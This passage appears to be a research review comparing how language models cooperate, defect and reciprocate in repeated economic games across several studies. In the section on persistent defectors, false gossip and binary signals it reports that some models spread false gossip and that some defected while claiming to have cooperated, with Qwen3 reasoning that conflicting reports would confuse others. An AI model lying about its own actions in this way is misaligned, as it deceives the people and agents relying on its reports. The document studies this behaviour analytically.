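| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
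| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |

Every conventional model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. Llama contributed 18.7 tokens, slightly more than the 18.3 that Piedrahita and colleagues report for people. Most models were run five times, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were run once each because of the cost.

The reasoning models failed in different ways. Contributions by o1-mini declined to zero. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini mostly contributed a fixed amount of about 10 tokens, which is hardly free riding. The other two swung between high and low contributions.

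The three rows for o3-mini count against the paper's main claim. The same model contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6. The comparison between model families is less direct, because o1-mini and Llama differ in size, developer and training as well as in how much they reason.

More effort made o3-mini's groups poorer. Before sanctions, a group's average payoff is 40 plus 0.6 times its average contribution, which gives 47.5 for o3-mini at high effort. Rewards only move tokens between members, while each punishment token removes four in total. The gap between 47.5 and the actual average of 37.0 implies about 2.6 punishment tokens per agent per round. The group would have done better if nobody had contributed or punished, which would have left everyone with 40. By the same calculation, GPT-4o's agents punished almost nobody.

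*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also reports that reasoning reduces cooperation in economic games, and that models such as o1 lower a group's cooperation even when only some members reason explicitly. But it finds that reasoning reduces punishment of norm violators as well, whereas in the other paper o3-mini punished more when it reasoned more.

### Why the conventional models contributed

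GPT-4o sorted the agents' written reasons for their contributions into categories. Agents from the cooperative models appealed to cooperation 92% of the time, compared with 28% for o1-mini. They also mentioned maximizing payoffs more often than o1-mini did (85% against 51%). Llama, for instance, contributed all 20 tokens in order to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". But if nobody else reacts, contributing lowers Llama's own payoff, since each token returns only 0.23 to the contributor.

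Llama's agents also reasoned that others would reward a large contribution, and they may have been right. Llama's payoffs and its ratio of punishments to rewards imply that each agent gave away roughly 18 reward tokens a round, nearly its whole allowance. Contributing 20 tokens costs an agent 15.4 tokens after its share of the project's return, so contributing was profitable if the others withheld their rewards from agents that contributed nothing. In that case, Llama's agents sacrificed tokens only by rewarding others, which an anonymous agent has no selfish reason to do.

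Piedrahita and colleagues varied the game for Llama and o1-mini, with one run per variation, and concluded that each model's behaviour was robust. Llama always contributed at least 86% of its tokens. Presenting the game as a story about community members investing in a project reduced o1-mini's share of very low contributions from 69% to 46%, so the wording mattered somewhat. Raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5 increased the return on contributions, yet o1-mini's average contribution fell to 1.4 tokens. This is odd if o1-mini was calculating its advantage, as supposed, but a single run may be misleading.

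### When a selfish donor should cooperate

Zhu and colleagues use the donor game, in which a donor can give up c so that a recipient gains b. Agents alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner twice. Four propositions state when selfish agents can sustain cooperation. The propositions use subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

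1. With a known end, everyone defects in every round, by backward induction. A complete public record of past behaviour doesn't help.
2. With an open end but private information, everyone still defects. Only the recipient knows what the donor did, and the two never meet again.
3. With an open end and a complete public record, cooperation can be an equilibrium if γ ≥ c/b. The discount factor γ is the weight that an agent gives to a payoff one round away, and it works like the continuation probability δ in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.
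4. The same condition applies if agents know one another's behaviour only through public gossip, provided that the gossip is truthful.

To derive the condition, take a donor who pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c again in the round after that, and so on. The value of this sequence is

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

If a donor who refuses gets a bad reputation and no further help, refusing is worth 0. Cooperating is at least as good when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. In the experiments c is 1 and b is 5, so the threshold is 0.2. The usual setting of γ = 0.99 is well above that, so cooperating is better than refusing.

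The proof of the second proposition relies on the assumption that agents respond only to public information. Without it, a recipient who had been refused could refuse others in turn, and the refusals could spread through a small population until they reached the original defector. Economists have used such chains to construct cooperative equilibria among strangers. The fourth proposition has a more serious problem, which concerns the treatment of defectors.

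Public information doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because everyone defecting remains an equilibrium in every version of the game. Only an experiment can therefore show what language models do with gossip.

### Eight models with and without gossip

In the gossip system, the recipient sees what the donor did and broadcasts a message about it to everyone. The recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes the message in its own words. All messages stay in a permanent log, which donors read before deciding whether to help. Recipients can punish donors by criticizing them without giving anything up, whereas players in the public goods game must spend tokens to punish.

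Nine agents, all running on the same model, make 36 donation decisions in each game, one for every possible pair, so each agent is the donor four times. The open-ended game also stops after 36 decisions, but the prompt says that it continues indefinitely. The table gives the share of donors that cooperated, averaged over five runs at temperature 0. In the first three columns of results, γ is 0.99.

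| Model | Open end, no gossip | Open end, gossip | Known end, gossip | Open end, gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat models** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
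| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| *Equilibrium* | 0% | 0 to 100% | 0% | 0% |

(A known end without gossip is missing because the published figures for GPT-4o mini seem to come from a different game. They list a payoff of 0.90 a round, about twice what its cooperation rate of 23% would earn here.)

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models when the interaction had no known end. Cooperation then averaged 87% for the chat models and 85% for the reasoning models, so the two groups hardly differed when cooperating could benefit an agent. When the end was known and it could not, the chat models still averaged 38%, while the reasoning models averaged less than 1%.

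The chat models varied widely around their average. GPT-4o mini accounts for most of the excess cooperation, and with gossip it cooperated almost always, regardless of what was in the prompt about the future. It also kept opening with cooperation in the Payne and Alloui-Cros tournament where most matches ended after one round. DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat never cooperated in two of the three conditions where the only equilibrium is defection, and cooperated 27% of the time in the third.

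Weak reasoning can also lead to too little cooperation. In one example, Gemini defected on the grounds that others had no way to respond to its choice, although this version of the game included gossip.

Zhu and colleagues list Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct as reasoning models but describe both in an appendix as weaker at reasoning. Both completely stopped cooperating when the researchers removed the step in which agents reflect on past rounds, while the other six models still cooperated at least 97% of the time. Leaving out Kimi and Qwen makes the argument for incentive-following look stronger, because DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini stay within two percentage points of full cooperation or full defection in every column.

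DeepSeek-V3.1 offers the cleanest comparison because Chat and Reasoner are the same model with thinking turned off and on, respectively. Thinking made little difference in the first three conditions. At γ = 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, thinking reduced cooperation from 27% to 0%. In a second game, a prisoner's dilemma between strangers with gossip and no fixed end, it raised cooperation from 68% to 100%. Both changes are in the direction Zhu and colleagues predict.

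Their simulated market gave the opposite result. Sellers choose between high and low quality, and low quality always earns the seller 1 more, whatever the buyer does. Without gossip a seller has no reputation to protect, yet o4-mini's sellers chose high quality 82% of the time. The four reasoning models averaged 35%, compared with 4% for the chat models. By the paper's standard, the reasoning models over-cooperated here. With gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner rose from 11% to 99% high quality, while o4-mini barely changed, at 83%.

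The prompts also contributed to the defection. They described every agent as selfish, far-sighted and rational, and in the main experiments they named backward induction as the method for a game with a known end. A model that defects throughout such a game is following its instructions competently. Zhu and colleagues removed the game-theory advice only from open-ended games, where average cooperation changed little, so nobody knows how often the reasoning models would have defected without it in games with a known end.

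### Persistent defectors, false gossip and binary signals

Zhu and colleagues tested exploitation by adding a greedy agent that always defected and never sent messages. The other agents criticized it and helped it less as it kept defecting. The researchers also added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they checked the accusations against their own experience and other reports.

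Ordinary agents sometimes produced false gossip without being told to. Gemini praised a donor named Jack for cooperating when he had defected. In another game, Qwen3 accepted a donation from Jack and then announced that he had defected.

Further tests changed the messages. In one, donors could also report on their own actions, truthfully or not. In two others, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1. The digits had an agreed meaning in one of these tests (1 for approval, 0 for warning) and none in the other. All of these games were open-ended, with γ = 0.99.

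| Model | Ordinary gossip | Donors also report | 0 or 1, agreed meaning | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 73% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 47% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 81% | 10% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 56% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
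| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 99% | 20% |

Zhu and colleagues describe the system as robust to dishonest self-reports for most models. Five of the eight kept cooperating at a high rate, but cooperation collapsed for Llama 4, Kimi and Qwen3, which often defected and claimed to have cooperated. Recipients could still expose the lie. Qwen3 expected this in its first round as a donor, but reasoned that conflicting reports would leave others uncertain.

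The paper also concludes that binary signals can't replace gossip in natural language. The results clearly support this for most models when the signals had no agreed meaning. Cooperation by o4-mini fell from 98% to 20%, and its stated reason was that a signal nobody could interpret would not protect its reputation. When the signals had an agreed meaning, four models cooperated no more than a percentage point less than with full gossip. The other four showed larger drops, but none was much larger than its standard error, so five runs per condition can't establish that natural-language gossip worked better than these signals.

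### Whether a defector can return

The proof of the fourth proposition applies grim trigger to reputation. Once a recipient has reported an agent for defecting, no donor ever helps that agent again. The agent then gains nothing by cooperating, so it should defect for the rest of the game. A false report has the same effect as a true one, so a mistake ends cooperation permanently, as it does between two grim-trigger players, but here the wrongly reported agent loses every partner instead of one.

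Language-model agents don't have to follow the proof. When Qwen3 falsely accused Jack, it advised others to withhold help only until he showed he was willing to reciprocate. But no experiment in the paper includes a defector who reforms. The greedy agent never stops defecting, so the other agents' refusal to help it doesn't show whether they would forgive one that did. An agent that defected on its first donation and cooperated on the remaining three would test this, much as the defect-once partner tested GPT-4.

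The proof also leaves out what happens to those who punish. Suppose Anna has a good reputation and meets Ben, whom others have reported for defecting. Under the strategy, she should refuse to help him, and he should truthfully report that she defected, after which nobody will help her again. If γ is above c/b, she would do better to help Ben, lose c once and keep her reputation. The strategy is therefore not the equilibrium described in the proof. Cooperation may still be possible with gossip, but it needs a different strategy.

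Image scoring has the same weakness, and norms of justified punishment correct it. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, which shares several authors with *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to play against a fixed population with such norms. The agent, which is not a language model, earned 99% of what it would have earned under full cooperation.

The test with the greedy agent could not show whether language models excuse a justified refusal, because the greedy agent stayed silent when others refused it. If it had truthfully reported each refusal, the log would have included complaints against good agents, and their later partners would have had to work out that the refusals were justified. The stable norms described by game theorists excuse justified refusals and also restore the reputation of a bad player who helps a good one. Free-form gossip could express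 such a norm, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether it did.

### The finite-game objection

Zhu and colleagues criticize Vallinder and Hughes's generational experiment for using "finite-horizon social dilemmas where cooperation is not an equilibrium". The game stopped after 12 rounds, but Vallinder and Hughes did not tell their agents when it would end. The first proposition applies only if agents know this, as stated in its proof.

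The objection would apply equally to Zhu and colleagues' own experiment, since their "infinite" games stopped after 36 donations. In both studies the games had an end that the prompt didn't reveal, but Zhu and colleagues told the agents that play would continue indefinitely and gave them a value for γ, while Vallinder and Hughes left them to guess. Recipients in the 2024 game received twice the amount donated, so c/b was 0.5, and in the simple model cooperation could be an equilibrium for agents that thought another round was at least 50% likely. Some agents did guess that the game would end, since one Claude strategy included a clause for the final rounds. It is fair to criticize the 2024 design for leaving the agents' expectations uncertain, but that uncertainty doesn't make their cooperation irrational.

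A second, sounder criticism is that Vallinder and Hughes gave donors an accurate record of earlier donations, which in practice somebody would have to collect and verify. Gossip removes the need for that work but introduces errors and lies.

### Where the predictions conflict

Both groups expect reasoning models to cooperate less than conventional ones when cooperation doesn't pay, and results from the donor game with a known end support this. The groups disagree about situations where a selfish agent with enough foresight would cooperate. If reasoning itself pushes models towards free riding, as Piedrahita and colleagues suggest, reasoning models should do worse there too. In the open-ended donor game with gossip they did about equally well, and in the prisoner's dilemma between strangers they did better, averaging 79% compared with 51%.

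This is evidence against the idea that reasoning generally harms cooperation, but these agents' prompts told them to consider the long term, whereas Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal. A reasoning model might free ride by default and still cooperate when told to maximize its future payoffs, which would be consistent with both sets of results.

Nor does the public goods game fit neatly into the category of games where cooperation doesn't pay. Suppose all seven agents are in one group and contribute everything until somebody holds back, after which nobody contributes again. This threat works without names, because everybody can see that a contribution is missing. An agent that contributes gets 32 tokens a round. One that keeps its 20 tokens gets 47.4 once and 20 from then on. Contributing is at least as good when

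δ ≥ (47.4 − 32)/(47.4 − 20) = 0.56.

The agents didn't know when the game would end, so a selfish agent could reasonably have contributed if it expected the others to respond in this way. Free riding was one response to the incentives and full contribution could have been another, so the claim that reasoning models follow incentives doesn't explain why o1-mini ended up with the worse one.

A direct test would be to run DeepSeek-V3.1 through the public goods game with thinking on and off, with and without an instruction to maximize long-term payoffs, and with either changing or permanent names. If thinking reduced contributions even with the instruction and permanent names, Piedrahita and colleagues would be right that reasoning itself is the cause. If it reduced them only without those additions, the cause would be the model's default assumptions when it has no stated goal or lasting reputation.

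The two groups also disagree about what counts as success, and no experiment can settle that. In the donor game with a known end, GPT-4o mini agents cooperated 96% of the time and earned 1.92 points a round, while o4-mini agents earned 0.04. Zhu and colleagues call the GPT-4o mini result irrational, but Piedrahita and colleagues would call it successful cooperation. That result depended on the other agents cooperating too, since all nine ran on the same model. A single defector among them would have earned more than the others for as long as they kept helping it.

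## Grudges and reciprocity across 25 models, 2026

Most of the experiments so far compared fewer than ten models, too few to separate a developer's general tendency from the quirks of one release. In a preprint from April 2026, Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso calls three of Google's Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they almost never cooperated right after a defection. His figures don't show whether they would have cooperated again once their partner did.

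### Two designs and ten cooperation games

Sixteen mostly small, cheap models played five matches per combination against one another, copies of themselves and scripted opponents. Nine larger models played only the scripted opponents, once per combination, because each of their matches cost 10 to 30 times as much. The whole project produced 51,906 matches and cost $1,950.

The prompts follow the format of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, so every model knew which round was the last.

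The cooperation rates come from ten games, although one of the preprint's charts labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. The other three involve a shared resource, a restaurant bill that the diners split equally, and a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60% of people go. It isn't obvious which choice is cooperative in the bar game.

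The "harsh" prisoner's dilemma has a similar problem. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 7 points and the cooperator gets 0, while two cooperators get 3 each. Two players who take turns exploiting each other therefore average 3.5 points each per round, more than they would get by always cooperating, but their cooperation rate would be only 50%.

Affonso describes a 48-fold spread in cooperation and contrasts it with how similarly the models played games of coordination and competition. The ratio is large mainly because GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate is close to zero. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is a fairer comparison. It is 0.06 for coordination and about 0.5 when calculated from the 25 published cooperation rates, so the models did differ much more in cooperation than in coordination.

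### The reciprocity types

Affonso classifies the models by how often they cooperated after the opponent cooperated and after it defected. Strict reciprocators cooperate in more than 60% of rounds after cooperation and fewer than 10% after defection. Grudge-holders also cooperate in more than 60% of rounds after cooperation, but in fewer than 3% after defection. Unconditional defectors cooperate in fewer than 20% of rounds after cooperation and fewer than 10% after defection. Anti-reciprocators cooperate more after defection than after cooperation. An appendix adds two categories, moderate and weak reciprocators, for the eight models that fit none of these four types.

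| Model | Overall cooperation | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator |
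| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |

GPT-4.1 meets the definition of a grudge-holder, so its label is a mistake. Gemini 3 Pro only just meets it, having cooperated after 5 of 181 defections; a sixth time would have put it above the 3% limit. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179, so its label differs from Gemini 3 Pro's because of a handful of moves.

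The evidence for Gemini 3 Flash is much stronger. It cooperated after about 6 of 1,875 defections, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so after about 120 of 2,370 in the same design. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came close to grim trigger in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, forgave 11.1% of defections here and counts as a moderate reciprocator.

In a ten-round match, the strict reciprocators' forgiveness rates of 4 to 9% are too low to keep a single defection from locking both players into permanent retaliation, contrary to Affonso's claim. A player who forgives 4.5% of defections forgives about one in 22 on average. Claude can end the retaliation sooner only if its opponent cooperates first and Claude then responds in kind.

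### Do the Gemini models hold grudges?

Affonso interprets near-zero forgiveness as a sign of grim trigger, but tit-for-tat also scores zero. The two strategies can be told apart only when an opponent defects and then returns to cooperation, and no table in the preprint reports what the models did in that situation. The 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma also don't include the agent that defected once and then always cooperated, which exposed GPT-4's permanent defection in 2023.

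Some of the scripts would work nearly as well. Reverse tit-for-tat opens with a defection and then does the opposite of the player's previous move, so it keeps cooperating with a player who keeps defecting. Over ten rounds, grim trigger would cooperate with it once, and tit-for-tat would do so five times. The appendix charts each model's cooperation against each script in the standard prisoner's dilemma, and Affonso states that the public dataset contains every round. A reanalysis could therefore answer the question without new matches.

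The published averages allow a rough comparison with grim trigger and tit-for-tat. If the scripts with no stated first move open with cooperation, grim trigger would cooperate after about 80% of the 13 scripts' cooperative moves, and tit-for-tat after all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 93%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after roughly 87%, excluding the last round, in which it always defected. Including that round lowers its rate to 78%, close to grim trigger's.

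Both models fall between the two strategies, with Gemini somewhat nearer to grim trigger and Claude nearer to tit-for-tat. The six-point gap is weak evidence of a difference in forgiveness, because the averages also include games other than the prisoner's dilemma, and the scripts may have played differently in those games.

Written explanations from another experiment are weak evidence against a permanent grudge. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners and explained each move. In one condition, the partner had a good reputation but defected in the first round, then showed a regretful face. Gemini 3 defected in response but wrote that it would be open to cooperating again if the partner did, whereas a grim-trigger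 player would never cooperate again. Claude and GPT-5.2 gave similar explanations. These are single published examples, though, and a model may not act on what it writes.

### Llama's reversed reciprocity

Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its opponent defected than after its opponent cooperated. Affonso writes that this matches no known heuristic and suggests that an opponent could exploit it by defecting. But a player that mostly defects and uses win-stay lose-shift would show the same pattern, because it keeps defecting after exploiting a cooperator and switches to cooperation after mutual defection. Llama's cooperation rates are too low for a strict version of this strategy, but a player that switched only some of the time could produce them.

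Pooling the games could also produce the pattern. If Llama cooperated more in games where its opponents defected more, the combined figures would show a reversal even if Llama ignored its opponents' moves within each game. Separate rates for each game would show whether pooling is the cause.

Llama's forgiveness rate is similar to the one Pal and colleagues found for Llama 3.3. Its low overall cooperation is more surprising, because only four models cooperated less here, whereas Llama contributed the most in Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game. The rewards available in that game probably explain part of the difference.

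### The last round

The models differed widely in the last round, when a defection can no longer lead to retaliation.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
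| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The preprint's abstract gives 57% as the last-round cooperation rate for Anthropic's frontier models in general, but that isn't true of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The sudden drop to zero isn't unique to Google's models either, since GPT-4.1 behaved almost identically to Gemini 3 Pro.

Affonso offers two explanations for the Claude result. The Claude models may pursue cooperation for its own sake, as what he calls a terminal value. In support, he notes that they cite fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasons even in the last round. Alternatively, they may not be inclined to apply backward induction to decisions about cooperation. He acknowledges that his design can't rule out the second possibility.

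Claude was probably less hesitant to cooperate than the 57% figure suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of 72 matches in round nine and 41 of 72 in round ten, so the approaching end had no visible effect. Because it rarely cooperated right after a defection, most of its 31 defections in round ten were probably retaliation. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's larger models cooperated 100% of the time with a script that always cooperates. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round with generous partners and generally defected against hostile ones.

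Claude therefore seems to have reciprocated in the last round as it had in earlier ones. This could reflect a concern for fairness, or a habit of copying the opponent's previous move without considering how many rounds remain.

De Melo and colleagues provide some evidence that Claude had not misread the payoffs. They also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in every round of that game, even with hostile partners, though they had mostly defected against the same partners in the prisoner's dilemma. So Claude could tell when defection earned more. A direct test of the two readings would be to ask Claude, just before the last move, which option earns more and whether the partner can still respond. If it answered both questions correctly and still cooperated, ignorance of the incentive could not be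 the reason.

Affonso compares the Gemini 3 models to a player who builds a reputation in order to exploit it at the end, but a player who reciprocates sincerely and knows that the last round is different would make the same moves. Gemini 3 also didn't defect in the last round of every experiment. When de Melo and colleagues paired it with generous partners, it always cooperated in that round if the partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more often when the partner's face showed cooperative emotions. GPT-5.2 always defected in that round. Affonso's prompts included neither reputations nor faces, and either could explain the different results.

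### Drift between releases

Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's releases and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. The OpenAI sequence runs from GPT-4o Mini through GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5 Nano, so it varies in both release date and model size, and it omits the larger models. Sorting the releases by size makes the results clearer and keeps each comparison within one of the two designs.

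| Product line | Cooperation in successive releases |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
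| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

Cooperation declined in both of OpenAI's small-model lines, Mini and Nano. In OpenAI's larger models, cooperation fell by 31 points and then mostly recovered. Google's Flash models became steadily more cooperative, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro. Cooperation can therefore change a great deal between neighbouring releases, and neither company's models show a single trend.

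Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, defection rose less than twofold, from 49.7% to 93.7% of rounds, while cooperation fell eightfold. Affonso confuses defection with cooperation, and GPT-5 Mini with GPT-5 Nano, in warning that a business making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times more often.

The results of de Melo and colleagues differ again. Average cooperation was 42.9% for GPT-4o and 54.4% for GPT-5.2, while Claude stayed at 57% from version 3.5 to Sonnet 4.6. In the main runs, they asked only the newer models to explain each move, which may have influenced the choices. Even so, their results give no sign of a general decline in cooperation across OpenAI's models.

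Differences in the opponents models faced also complicate Affonso's claim that Anthropic's larger models are more cooperative than its small ones. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39 to 40% of rounds, compared with 69 to 72% for the larger models. But Haiku played mostly other language models, and its opponents cooperated half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 played only scripts, which cooperated with it 72% of the time.

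If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus and responded at its usual rates, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%. Opus cooperated 68% of the time. Differences in their opponents' behavior could therefore account for almost half of the gap. Some of that share may still be due to the models themselves, because a more cooperative player draws more cooperation from others.

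Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning capability does. The published rates support this mainly for Anthropic. OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so for these two companies the developer is a weak predictor of how a model will play. Zúñiga Bolívar also found that his results correlated most strongly with the developer, but in his experiment OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model.

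Turning reasoning on made little difference to cooperation in Affonso's two direct comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 39.8% to 39.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 28.5% to 26.5%. These results give little support to the idea, discussed in the previous section, that reasoning itself makes models less cooperative.

### How much depends on the prompt

Affonso used one style of prompt throughout. He had planned prompts with cover stories, stated goals and personalities but did not run them at scale. The published rates therefore reflect how each model responded to a bare description of a game between two anonymous players.

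Other wordings can change the results substantially. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested four models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs for each version of the prompt. They gave GPT-5.2 a strategic personality and changed only the format of its description in the prompt. When two copies played each other, cooperation was 98.2% with a plain description and 23.0% with a more descriptive one. Against fixed opponents, the same change shifted cooperation by 27 percentage points on average.

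Affonso's prompts included no personality, so a second test by Ye and colleagues is closer to his set-up. They described the game neutrally, in moral terms or as a matter of risk. The largest difference between two descriptions was 19 points for GPT-5.2, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, and 3 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

If such figures are typical, Affonso's largest contrasts are probably reliable. GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano are 49 points apart, much more than any of these effects. His ranking of models within 10 or 20 points of one another is much less reliable, and so are labels that depend on one or two percentage points of forgiveness.

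Language may also matter. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that models often reversed their behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma between English and Vietnamese, and those that did better in one language tended to do worse in the other. GPT-4o also became more selfish when the researchers scaled down all the payoffs, although this doesn't change the strategic problem.

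### Newer models in a game of shared risk

Nobody appears to have published a repeated prisoner's dilemma study with models released after April 2026. The closest study, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), used a different repeated game. It tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which are both newer than any model in Affonso's study.

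Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below the target of 120 units, all of them lose their remaining units with probability p. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 2 units a round and has 20 left at the end. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The group therefore does better by reaching the target when p is above 0.5, and by contributing nothing when p is below 0.5.

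Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when the risk was zero. Huynh and colleagues then removed the moral wording and told the models that only their own payoff mattered. With this prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

The researchers also asked some models separately whether contributing a fair share or contributing nothing had the higher expected payoff. Several answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but kept contributing the same amount. Claude may likewise have cooperated in the last round while knowing that defection had the higher payoff.

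The models also responded weakly to their partners. In one condition, five scripted partners never contributed. A single player could supply at most 40 units of the 120-unit target, so every contribution was wasted, yet every model contributed at least some of the time. A player who retaliated as readily as Gemini 3 Flash did in Affonso's games would have stopped after the first round. The prompt may explain some of this persistence, since the standard version included a statement that the group "must" reach the target and a hint at an equal split.

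Huynh and colleagues also used the measured payoffs to simulate populations in which agents tend to copy higher earners. With six agents, all playing together, selection favoured the model that contributed least, because whoever gives least always finishes ahead of the rest of the group. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share. In a larger population, an agent that causes its group to fail can finish behind agents in groups that succeed.
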